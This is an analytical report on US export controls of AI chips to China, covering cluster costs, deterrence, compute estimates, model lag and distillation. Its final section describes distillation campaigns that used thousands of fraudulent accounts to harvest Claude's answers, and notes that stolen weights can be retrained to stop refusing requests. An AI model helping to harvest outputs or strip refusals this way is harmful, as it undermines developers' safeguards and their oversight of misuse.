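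Renting a few older chips in China is not especially expensive. An H100 there rents for about $2.25 an hour, while a B300 abroad costs about $3.16 an hour for each H100's worth of arithmetic. But in early September, someone offering 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month H100 rental couldn't find any. The controls limit large quantities more than they raise the price of small ones. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* found H200 servers on offer in October at 132,000 yuan a month for five years, hardly less than the short-term rent, so owners seem to expect the scarcity to last.

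### A cluster of 100,000 H100e

A cluster also needs servers, networking and electricity. The figures here are round assumptions and exclude the cost of buildings. Servers and networking add $12,000 to the price of each bare chip; if the buyer gets complete servers, networking adds $5,000 per chip. The cluster runs for four years, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Including cooling, each B300 draws 2 kilowatts and each H100 or H200 draws 1.4. Huawei's chips need 2.5 times as much power as B300s to do the same amount of computation.

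The last column also assumes that Nvidia clusters reach 40% utilisation and Huawei's 30%, so a Huawei cluster has to be a third larger to do the same useful work.

| Route | Chips | Hardware | Power | Total | Total for equal useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300s at the US price | 44,000 | $3.2 billion | $0.25 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Licensed H200s | 100,000 | $3.9 billion | $0.39 billion | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
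| Smuggled B300s, April price | 44,000 | $5.7 billion | $0.25 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| H100 servers already in China | 100,000 | $6.8 billion | $0.39 billion | $7.2 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Ascend 950DTs | 200,000 | $9.9 billion | $0.62 billion | $10.5 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Smuggled B300s, November price | 44,000 | $17.8 billion | $0.25 billion | $18.1 billion | $18.1 billion |
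| B300s rented abroad for four years | 44,000 | Included | Included | $11.1 billion | $11.1 billion |

A company that relies on the 950DT therefore pays about four times as much as an American buyer. If the Huawei cluster reached only 20% utilisation, the company would pay six times as much. Using 910Cs would cost $5.6 billion to $8.3 billion, depending on what a board contains, but Huawei makes them mostly from stockpiled parts.

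Electricity is a small part of every total, and even free electricity would cut the bill for a 950DT cluster by only 6%. Nvidia's chief executive has nonetheless argued that China's abundant green energy lets its companies make do with a larger number of less efficient chips, as Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports. He had an interest in saying so, because the argument implies that refusing to sell Nvidia's chips achieves little.

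A customer can rent chips for just one training run, although renting them for four years looks expensive. At November rents, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion. American developers face similar rents, so a Chinese company that is allowed to rent pays little or nothing extra because of the controls.

These totals assume that a buyer can find this many chips without pushing up the price, which is least plausible for smuggled B300s and for H100s already in China. The H100 total is based on one quote for one server. Huawei would have to supply one customer with more than half of the 950DTs it is expected to make in 2026.

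### When an actor gives up

A simple decision model, which is not taken from any published source, helps to connect these costs with deterrence. An actor gives up only if, for every open route:

value of having the model late < cost of that route

The value of acquiring a frontier model is what the actor gains beyond what it could get by paying for access to someone else's. The cost should be net of anything the actor earns by using the chips for other work. If the value exceeds the cost on even one route, closing the others doesn't change the actor's decision.

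This example assumes a model loses half its value for each year of delay. The delays below are invented, and the costs are for the same amount of useful work, ignoring other earnings.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Worth taking if a model on time is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | $4.3 billion | 6 months | $6 billion |
| Rented B300s | $11.1 billion | 6 months | $16 billion |
| Smuggled B300s, November price | $18.1 billion | 6 months | $26 billion |
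| Ascend 950DTs | $14.0 billion | 12 months | $28 billion |

If all four routes are open, only actors who value the model at less than $6 billion give up. Closing the licensed route raises that threshold to $16 billion, and also closing rentals raises it to $26 billion. But stopping all smuggling while rentals remain open deters no one else in this example. Smuggling ranks ahead of Huawei's chips here, despite its higher bill, because the ranking includes the cost of delay.

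Nvidia has stopped licensed sales of the H200, and the November rule restricts large rentals abroad, but most Chinese companies can still legally rent chips in American data centres. Closing the other routes has barely raised costs for companies willing to do this. If a company is unwilling, perhaps because it fears surveillance, that fear is part of the deterrent.

### Large states, companies and small states

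A large state such as China can afford the extra cost. The 950DT cluster costs $10.5 billion more than an American one over four years, or $2.6 billion a year. China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about $51 billion, and it's only one source of state money. A state that wants a model for military use, or wants to stop depending on foreigners, will also value it for reasons that have little to do with sales. The extra cost alone won't make China give up on acquiring frontier models, though the shortage of chips may delay it.

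The largest Chinese companies can pay too. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $19 billion a year at the current exchange rate. The extra $2.6 billion would be about 14% of that annual figure. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia cards for inference in 2026, so they are willing to spend on this scale.

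DeepSeek's plans are the best evidence of how a smaller company reacts. *Huawei-Aktie* reports that the price of the 950DT rose by about 60% in three months and that DeepSeek still planned to install at least 160,000 of them. At the new price, those chips cost about $6 billion, $2.2 billion more than before the increase. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference, so its decision is weaker evidence of whether the price would deter it from a frontier training run.

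Start-ups have much less money. MiniMax had revenue of about $30 million in 2024, and even after rapid growth it would need investors to pay for a single $1.1 billion run. But it couldn't have afforded a $3.5 billion cluster at American prices either. The higher price matters most to companies that could raise $3.5 billion but not $14 billion, and China probably has only a handful of those. A company facing the higher price might also train a smaller model instead of giving up entirely.

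A smaller state can usually pay for access to an American model instead of building its own. If its own model would be worth only a few billion dollars more to it than that access, a bill of $14 billion or $18 billion is a deterrent. The controls then work mainly because the state can buy access. Countries under American sanctions can't, and one Shenzhen seller said that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years. They could hardly buy enough chips for a frontier cluster this way.

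### What the United States and its partners pay

The most obvious cost to the United States is lost sales. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). That revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October (张, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*, 2026). At that rate, the forecast loss is 10% to 14% of a year's data-centre revenue.

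Nvidia's Colette Kress said the rules would not affect the company's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Nvidia had reason to reassure its shareholders, just as it had reason to stress the value of the Chinese market when lobbying to sell there. Kress is probably right for now, but if supply catches up with demand, the rules will reduce Nvidia's revenue.

Critics of the controls also argue that Chinese sales pay for American research. Nvidia has spent roughly a tenth of its revenue on research in recent years. At that ratio, Jefferies' forecast would mean $4 billion to $6 billion less research spending. But Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, so it is not short of money for research. The argument is more convincing for makers of chipmaking machines, which have depended more on Chinese customers.

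Enforcement is cheap for the government. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, roughly the price of 60 B300 servers in Shenzhen. The budget doesn't include what companies spend on checking customers or the sales they turn down out of caution.

Data centres and banks in South-East Asia bear much of the cost of the remote-access rule. Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented computing power, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). UDN's *川普收緊晶片出口管制！亞洲資料中心消化算力 找美買家* reports that Singapore's three largest banks have begun asking data-centre clients who uses their chips.

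The fall in rents gives a rough idea of operators' losses. A company with 10,000 B300s loses about $46 million a year if the hourly rent per chip drops from $7.72 to $7.19, and far more if a large tenant leaves and nobody replaces it. American developers benefit because Asian operators are now offering them the spare capacity, but much of the evidence for that surplus comes from Liquid Compute and GPU Mart, two companies that make money when others trade computing power. Even the lower rent was 58% above the previous year's, so most operators should find new tenants if their contracts and lenders allow it.

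### Retaliation

China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures to the November rules but didn't specify any. China responded to earlier controls by restricting mineral exports. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS published the memory control, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in chips, optics and ammunition. China suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce.

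The direct damage from such a ban can be fairly small. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion. Rare earths give Beijing a stronger threat, because carmakers and weapons manufacturers need rare-earth magnets, which are made mostly in China, and can't quickly find another supplier.

This threat has already weakened the controls. After China tightened its rare-earth restrictions in October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend its new rule covering subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. The rule would have made it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries. Retaliation can therefore lower the cost of acquiring chips as well as hurt American industry. The threat will remain until the United States and its allies can make enough magnets themselves.

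## Measuring the effect on China's compute and models

High prices suggest that the controls have made computing power scarce in China, but prices don't show how much China has or whether its models are worse as a result. Published estimates put China's share of the world's AI computing power anywhere from 5% to 14%, and its best models from two to nine months behind American ones. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different things.

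### Three totals for China's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure for China's share. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and their share had been falling. Each of the biggest American cloud companies owned more, and Google owned about 25%. The 5% includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, but not smuggled chips, chips rented abroad or chips from smaller Chinese designers.

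ChinaTalk added up all of these and got about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Comparing its running total with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide makes the published shares easier to reconcile.

| Source of chips | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
| Huawei | 700,000 | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 1.4 million | 7% |
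| Smuggled | 450,000 | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Rented abroad | 1 million | 2.8 million | 14% |

The second row corresponds to Epoch AI's 5%. The fourth is close to the 10% that Epoch AI calculated from customs and production records. Those records cover chips that ended up in China since 2022, whoever owns them, and may include many smuggled servers. ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI, so the close match isn't independent confirmation. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

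ChinaTalk made a second estimate based on the work the chips do. It estimated that Chinese inference would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock, or 431,000 if deployed inference chips are busy 55% of the time. Training adds another 128,000. Assuming that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any given moment, ChinaTalk divided the total by 20% and again got 2.8 million.

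This agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumed 20%. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to correct for idle chips twice, since the 431,000 already includes them. Averaged over a year, training uses about 34,000 H100e, so the total at any moment is about 271,000, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese official's claim of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100s, which fits the estimates of the number of chips physically in China.

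All these totals understate China's inference capacity. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, according to ChinaTalk. These count as only 224,000 H100e but have the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million H100s.

The estimated size of the American lead also depends on which total is used. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI's import shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, give a ratio of about seven. The higher figure would be consistent with a count that leaves out smuggled chips.

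### Months behind

Most estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones measure the time between the release of an American model and the later release of a Chinese model that matches its score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

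Epoch AI's better-known figure of four months, from May 2026, is the average gap since January between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. The average gap in points was 8. An earlier version had put the gap at three months and about 7 points. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but comparing open models with closed ones isn't the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

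Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones can depend as much on the method as on the models. New models come out every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was therefore eight months behind or five, depending on which of the two it is compared with. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' models and measuring the distance between the lines.

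CAISI (2026), a US government body that tests AI models, used a technique from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit the results. Each 200-point increase in a model's score triples its odds of answering a question correctly. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would correctly answer about 93% of the questions that V4 Pro has an even chance of getting right.

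CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, though it was only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to publish. All the models scored at least 90% on school mathematics competitions, so those tests hardly separated them. The large differences came on tests that developers couldn't easily have trained for. On a private test of rewriting software in another language, for example, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't look at the results and then pick the tests that favoured American companies.

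*How far behind are open models?* also found that public tests underestimate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from private tests overstating the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve the open models badly.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models on hacking in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), performed about as well as an American model released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. The institute also ran each model ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best of its time, so the headline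 range of four to seven months slightly understates how far behind it is. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

| Measurement | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, five subject areas | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
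| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row is a forecast from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which suggests the lag could grow to nine months as access to rented chips shrinks and American companies make their models harder to copy.

Gaps reported as percentages are less useful. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A month later the best Chinese model was 17% behind the best American one on a Chinese ranking, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026),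 and 28% behind on the index that Tom's Hardware cites. The rankings use different tests, so these figures don't show that Chinese models got that much worse in a few weeks. A percentage gap also shrinks when the questions are so easy that every good model gets most of them right.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was the strongest evidence that China had caught up. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), translated from Bloomberg Businessweek, says it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model for a fraction of the cost. But British and American government testers found K3's hacking ability well behind that of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

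### What DeepSeek's $6 million bought

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known model that a Chinese company has trained without the best chips. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

The hours reported for V3 are believable, because at 40% utilisation they amount to 4 × 10^24 operations, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for R1, the model DeepSeek built on V3. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers understate their computing to look efficient, so it multiplies the V3 figure by 1.5, which would still raise the cost to only $8.4 million.

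The $5.6 million covers the final training run and the fine-tuning that followed. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. Buying the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used, with servers and networking, would cost about $80 million at the H200 prices used earlier. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend. Nvidia nonetheless lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day after R1's release, according to 80,000 Hours.

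DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His leaked remarks in 2026 about getting only 16,000 Huawei chips are consistent with that. But he has reasons to blame a shortage, since it excuses weak results and may help him get a bigger allocation. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 is better evidence because it admits a weakness in the product. It says V3.2 has less general knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek trained it with less computing power.

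### Which chips trained the later models

The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. The record is much less clear for V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. According to Tech Buzz China, Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but Huawei didn't specify in its statement which stage. Tech Buzz China calculates that 16,000 Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the reinforcement learning. It found no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's pre-training, the long first stage that takes the most computation. It thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

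Those Nvidia chips may include banned Blackwells. The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the story. Nobody has published a document or chip count that would confirm or refute the report.

The models aren't conclusive evidence either, because their training runs are small enough for legal chips. A run the size of V3.2's would take two months on 2,048 H800s. Tech Buzz China estimates that Kimi K3 needed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that Moonshot trained it on as much text as another Chinese developer used. That would take about 70 days on 10,000 H800s, and Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000.

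### Small runs, high scores

The size of these runs is the most direct sign that Chinese developers are short of computing power. The estimates and ECI scores here come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
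| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek's training runs hardly grew in 2025, although frontier runs typically grow about fivefold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used more compute than DeepSeek's models, an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but still less than GPT-4 used in 2023. If Tech Buzz China's estimate is right, K3, the best Chinese model of July 2026, took about as much compute to train as GPT-4 had more than three years earlier.

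Yet DeepSeek's V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4's score five months later, with less than 1% of the training compute. No published estimate of algorithmic progress is large enough to explain that. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Chinese developers also learn from American models' published methods and outputs, and public tests probably overstate their models' abilities. Whichever of these factors matters most, the compute used in the final training run is a poor predictor of how far behind a Chinese model will be.

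### A China without controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how good Chinese models would be today if Chinese companies had been able to buy any chip they wanted, which nobody can observe.

China might well have stayed behind without any controls, because its main obstacle is money. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, more than Alibaba plans to spend in three years. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), a statement to a House committee, Chan attributes China's shortage of computing power to both the controls and a lack of capital. European and Japanese companies can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, but every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

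The lag formula shows roughly how much the effect of the controls depends on what the American advantage would have been without them. If American companies have seven times China's computing power, both countries' training compute grows fivefold a year, and methods improve sixfold a year, the expected lag is log(7) / log(30) years, or about seven months. That matches Epoch AI's average, though partly by luck, because the sizes of individual runs differ by much more than sevenfold. If the American advantage would have been two to one without controls, the lag would have been about two and a half months, so the controls added about four and a half. If it would have been four to one, they added only two months. If China would have bought no more chips without the controls, they added nothing.

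That last possibility is hard to believe. By May 2026, Chinese companies had requested licences for chips that would cost about $92 billion at H200 prices. Even if they wanted only half of those chips, they would have bought far more than they got. The most reasonable guess is therefore that the controls added a few months to the lag. Their effect on the number of chips in China is much larger.

The controls were also tightened in stages, rather than all at once in October 2022. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 86% of its legally acquired foreign computing power after that date, in chips that Nvidia and AMD could still sell. China could also rent computing power abroad until November 2026. Most Chinese models released so far were therefore developed under leaky controls, so they are weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

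Models also appear long after developers buy the chips. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the United States stopped sales of the H800. People who called the controls a failure in January 2025 were mostly judging the 2022 threshold, which BIS had already replaced. The remote-access rule will affect models with the same delay, although Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has already postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips.

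Finally, the gap between American and Chinese models depends on what American companies do. A strong American release widens it immediately, and a pause in American development would narrow it even if Chinese developers progressed no faster than before.

### The case that the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point out that China has plenty of good researchers and a government that wants to lead in AI, but owns about 5% of the leading chips. Its developers train with a fraction of the computing power that American companies use, and DeepSeek says this makes its models worse.

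Supporters of the controls can also argue that how far China's best model lags is the wrong measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, which later measurements don't support, but it also argued that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. A country with seven times the chips can run many more copies of an equally good model, for research, business or the military. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's chip shortage will get worse as demand grows. If the aim is to limit how widely China can use AI, a seven-month lag and a large chip shortage are compatible with success.

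The chip shortage limits what China can run at home far more than it limits how widely its models spread. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so much of the inference happens on other people's chips. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers.

### The case that they failed

Critics can answer that an advantage of seven to one, or 16 to one, has given the United States a lead of about half a year. Chinese models' lag in hacking, one of the uses that worry BIS most, shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the controls were in force.

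The shortage may also have led Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. Chan describes how they turned to mixture-of-experts models and lower-precision arithmetic, largely out of necessity. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at list prices. The controls aren't the only reason V4 Pro is cheaper, since American companies are adopting these techniques too and prices partly reflect how much profit each company wants.

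Critics can also cite Meituan's training run on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that the run used 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as V3.2's, and took about 33 days on chips with less memory than an H800. But the resulting model, LongCat 2.0, scores well below frontier models, and outsiders can't verify how smoothly the training went.

Chan, who accepts much of both cases, concludes that the controls have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it.

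### Evidence that would separate them

The sizes of training runs would help measure the controls' effect if developers disclosed enough to estimate them. If Chinese runs stay near 10^25 operations while American ones pass 10^27, the compute shortage is preventing Chinese developers from training larger models. A Chinese run above 10^26 on domestic chips would seriously weaken the case for the controls. But Moonshot didn't publish how much text it used to train K3, and if developers disclose less, such estimates would be little better than guesses.

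Service limits are easier to observe. A company that lacks inference chips has to raise prices, restrict new accounts or slow its answers, as DeepSeek did in early 2025. By mid-2026 it was no longer clear that DeepSeek was short of chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers used 3 to 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that its Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to its smaller model. If Chinese companies start rationing access after the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals, the new rule is probably the reason.

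Developers' computing budgets for experiments would be the most informative measure, but outsiders know the least about them. The final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, so a developer can hide a severe shortage by cutting experiments and still complete one good run. The damage would appear a year later as fewer new ideas. Publicly listed Chinese developers disclose some research spending, which researchers could compare with what American companies spend per model.

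The November rule is also close to an experiment, because it affects companies unequally. ByteDance and Alibaba have relied heavily on rented chips in South-East Asia, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If the controls matter as much as supporters claim, ByteDance and Alibaba should decline relative to DeepSeek during 2027. Researchers would have to account for training runs that the two companies rushed to finish before February, and for any licences that BIS grants them.

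## Acquiring the capability without training a model from scratch

Chinese models score higher than the size of their training runs would suggest. American companies and security agencies attribute part of this to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An actor can also steal a finished model's weights or download published weights. All three routes need far less training compute than building a frontier model from scratch, so chip controls do less to block them.

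| Route | What the actor gets | Chips still needed | How good the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Answers that teach particular skills | Enough to train a base model, unless the actor starts from a published one | Can come close to the original on the copied skills, weaker elsewhere |
| Stolen weights | The complete model | Enough to run it | Identical at first, then increasingly out of date |
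| Published weights | The complete model, usually legally | Enough to run it, and a few to adapt it | A few months behind the best closed models |

### What distillation replaces

A distiller needs a base model that has already learned language and general knowledge from trillions of words. The distiller collects answers from a stronger model, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains the base model to write similar ones.

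Distillation mainly saves compute on reinforcement learning and research. If a base model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, it has to generate about 50 attempts to get one good solution to learn from. A stronger model might supply one immediately, using its owner's chips. Anthropic (2026) alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would give DeepSeek scores for its own reinforcement learning.

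Training on the collected answers takes little computation:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

Suppose a developer collects 150 million answers of 2,000 tokens each and uses them to train a model that uses 32 billion weights per token. The training takes about 5.8 × 10^22 operations, which is 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in two days. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $4.5 million.

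Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because distilling at scale "requires access to advanced chips". Training the base model and any large reinforcement learning stage do require them. But a developer that starts from published weights needs so few chips to train on another model's answers that no realistic chip control would stop it.

### The accusations and the replies

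In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of these and DeepSeek just over 150,000. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 million tokens, compared with the nearly 15 trillion it used to train V3. The exchanges Anthropic had found by then can explain only a small part of what DeepSeek's models can do, though DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

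In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The counts in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare.

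| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

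The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one from June, so the two can't be added together.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six Chinese developers and claimed that distillation formed "the core" of their development strategy. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The answers themselves may have cost little, and the larger missing cost is what American companies spent building models that could give them. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot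 of wide-scale distillation at the end of the month.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US government's claims "groundless and legally unsound". Liu Bin, a foreign ministry official, said some countries put too much emphasis on distillation, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*, a Russian article citing Bloomberg. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not respond to their request for comment.

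Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that American developers face many accusations of training on other people's data without permission. That is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't make the counts wrong. The counts should still be treated with caution, because they come from companies with a commercial interest in them and outsiders can't inspect those companies' logs. Anthropic also used its February accusations to argue for chip controls, which it has long supported.

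### How far distillation closes the gap

Nobody has published a test of how good Kimi K3 or Qwen would be without training on American models' answers. The most relevant public experiment is in DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights in two separate ways. With large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems in a school mathematics competition. With distillation, which meant training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, it solved 72.6%. R1 itself, a much larger model, solved 79.8%, so distillation closed most of the gap between R1 and the small model trained with reinforcement learning.

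DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, whereas American companies hide much of their models' reasoning from customers. Mathematics is also unusually easy to teach this way, because software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper led from Berkeley, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but closed little of the gap on tasks those answers didn't cover. DeepSeek's admission that V3.2 lacks general knowledge fits this pattern.

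A developer that relies on distillation also stays behind, because the stronger model has to exist first, but the delay can be short. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

New safeguards may provide a better test of how important distillation is. In October 2026 Anthropic said that they had cut the data distillers could harvest from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If distillation is as important as the agencies claim, and other American developers protect their models too, Chinese models should lose ground during 2027, particularly in the coding and multi-step tasks that distillers concentrated on. The remote-access rule will also reduce some developers' compute that year, so DeepSeek, which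 the rule affects less, may be the most informative case. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* predicts in its title that such defences will fail.

### Stolen and published weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the full result of the developer's training in a file small enough to fit on one hard drive. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests. But the stolen copy doesn't improve, so staying near the frontier would require repeated thefts or the thief's own training programme.

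There is no well-documented public case of a state or company stealing a leading American model's weights. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* points out that Alibaba is accused of obtaining answers, not the weights, source code or training data. The same article mentions a White House suspicion that China had already had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is possible without having its weights. The closest known case is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights someone posted online in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

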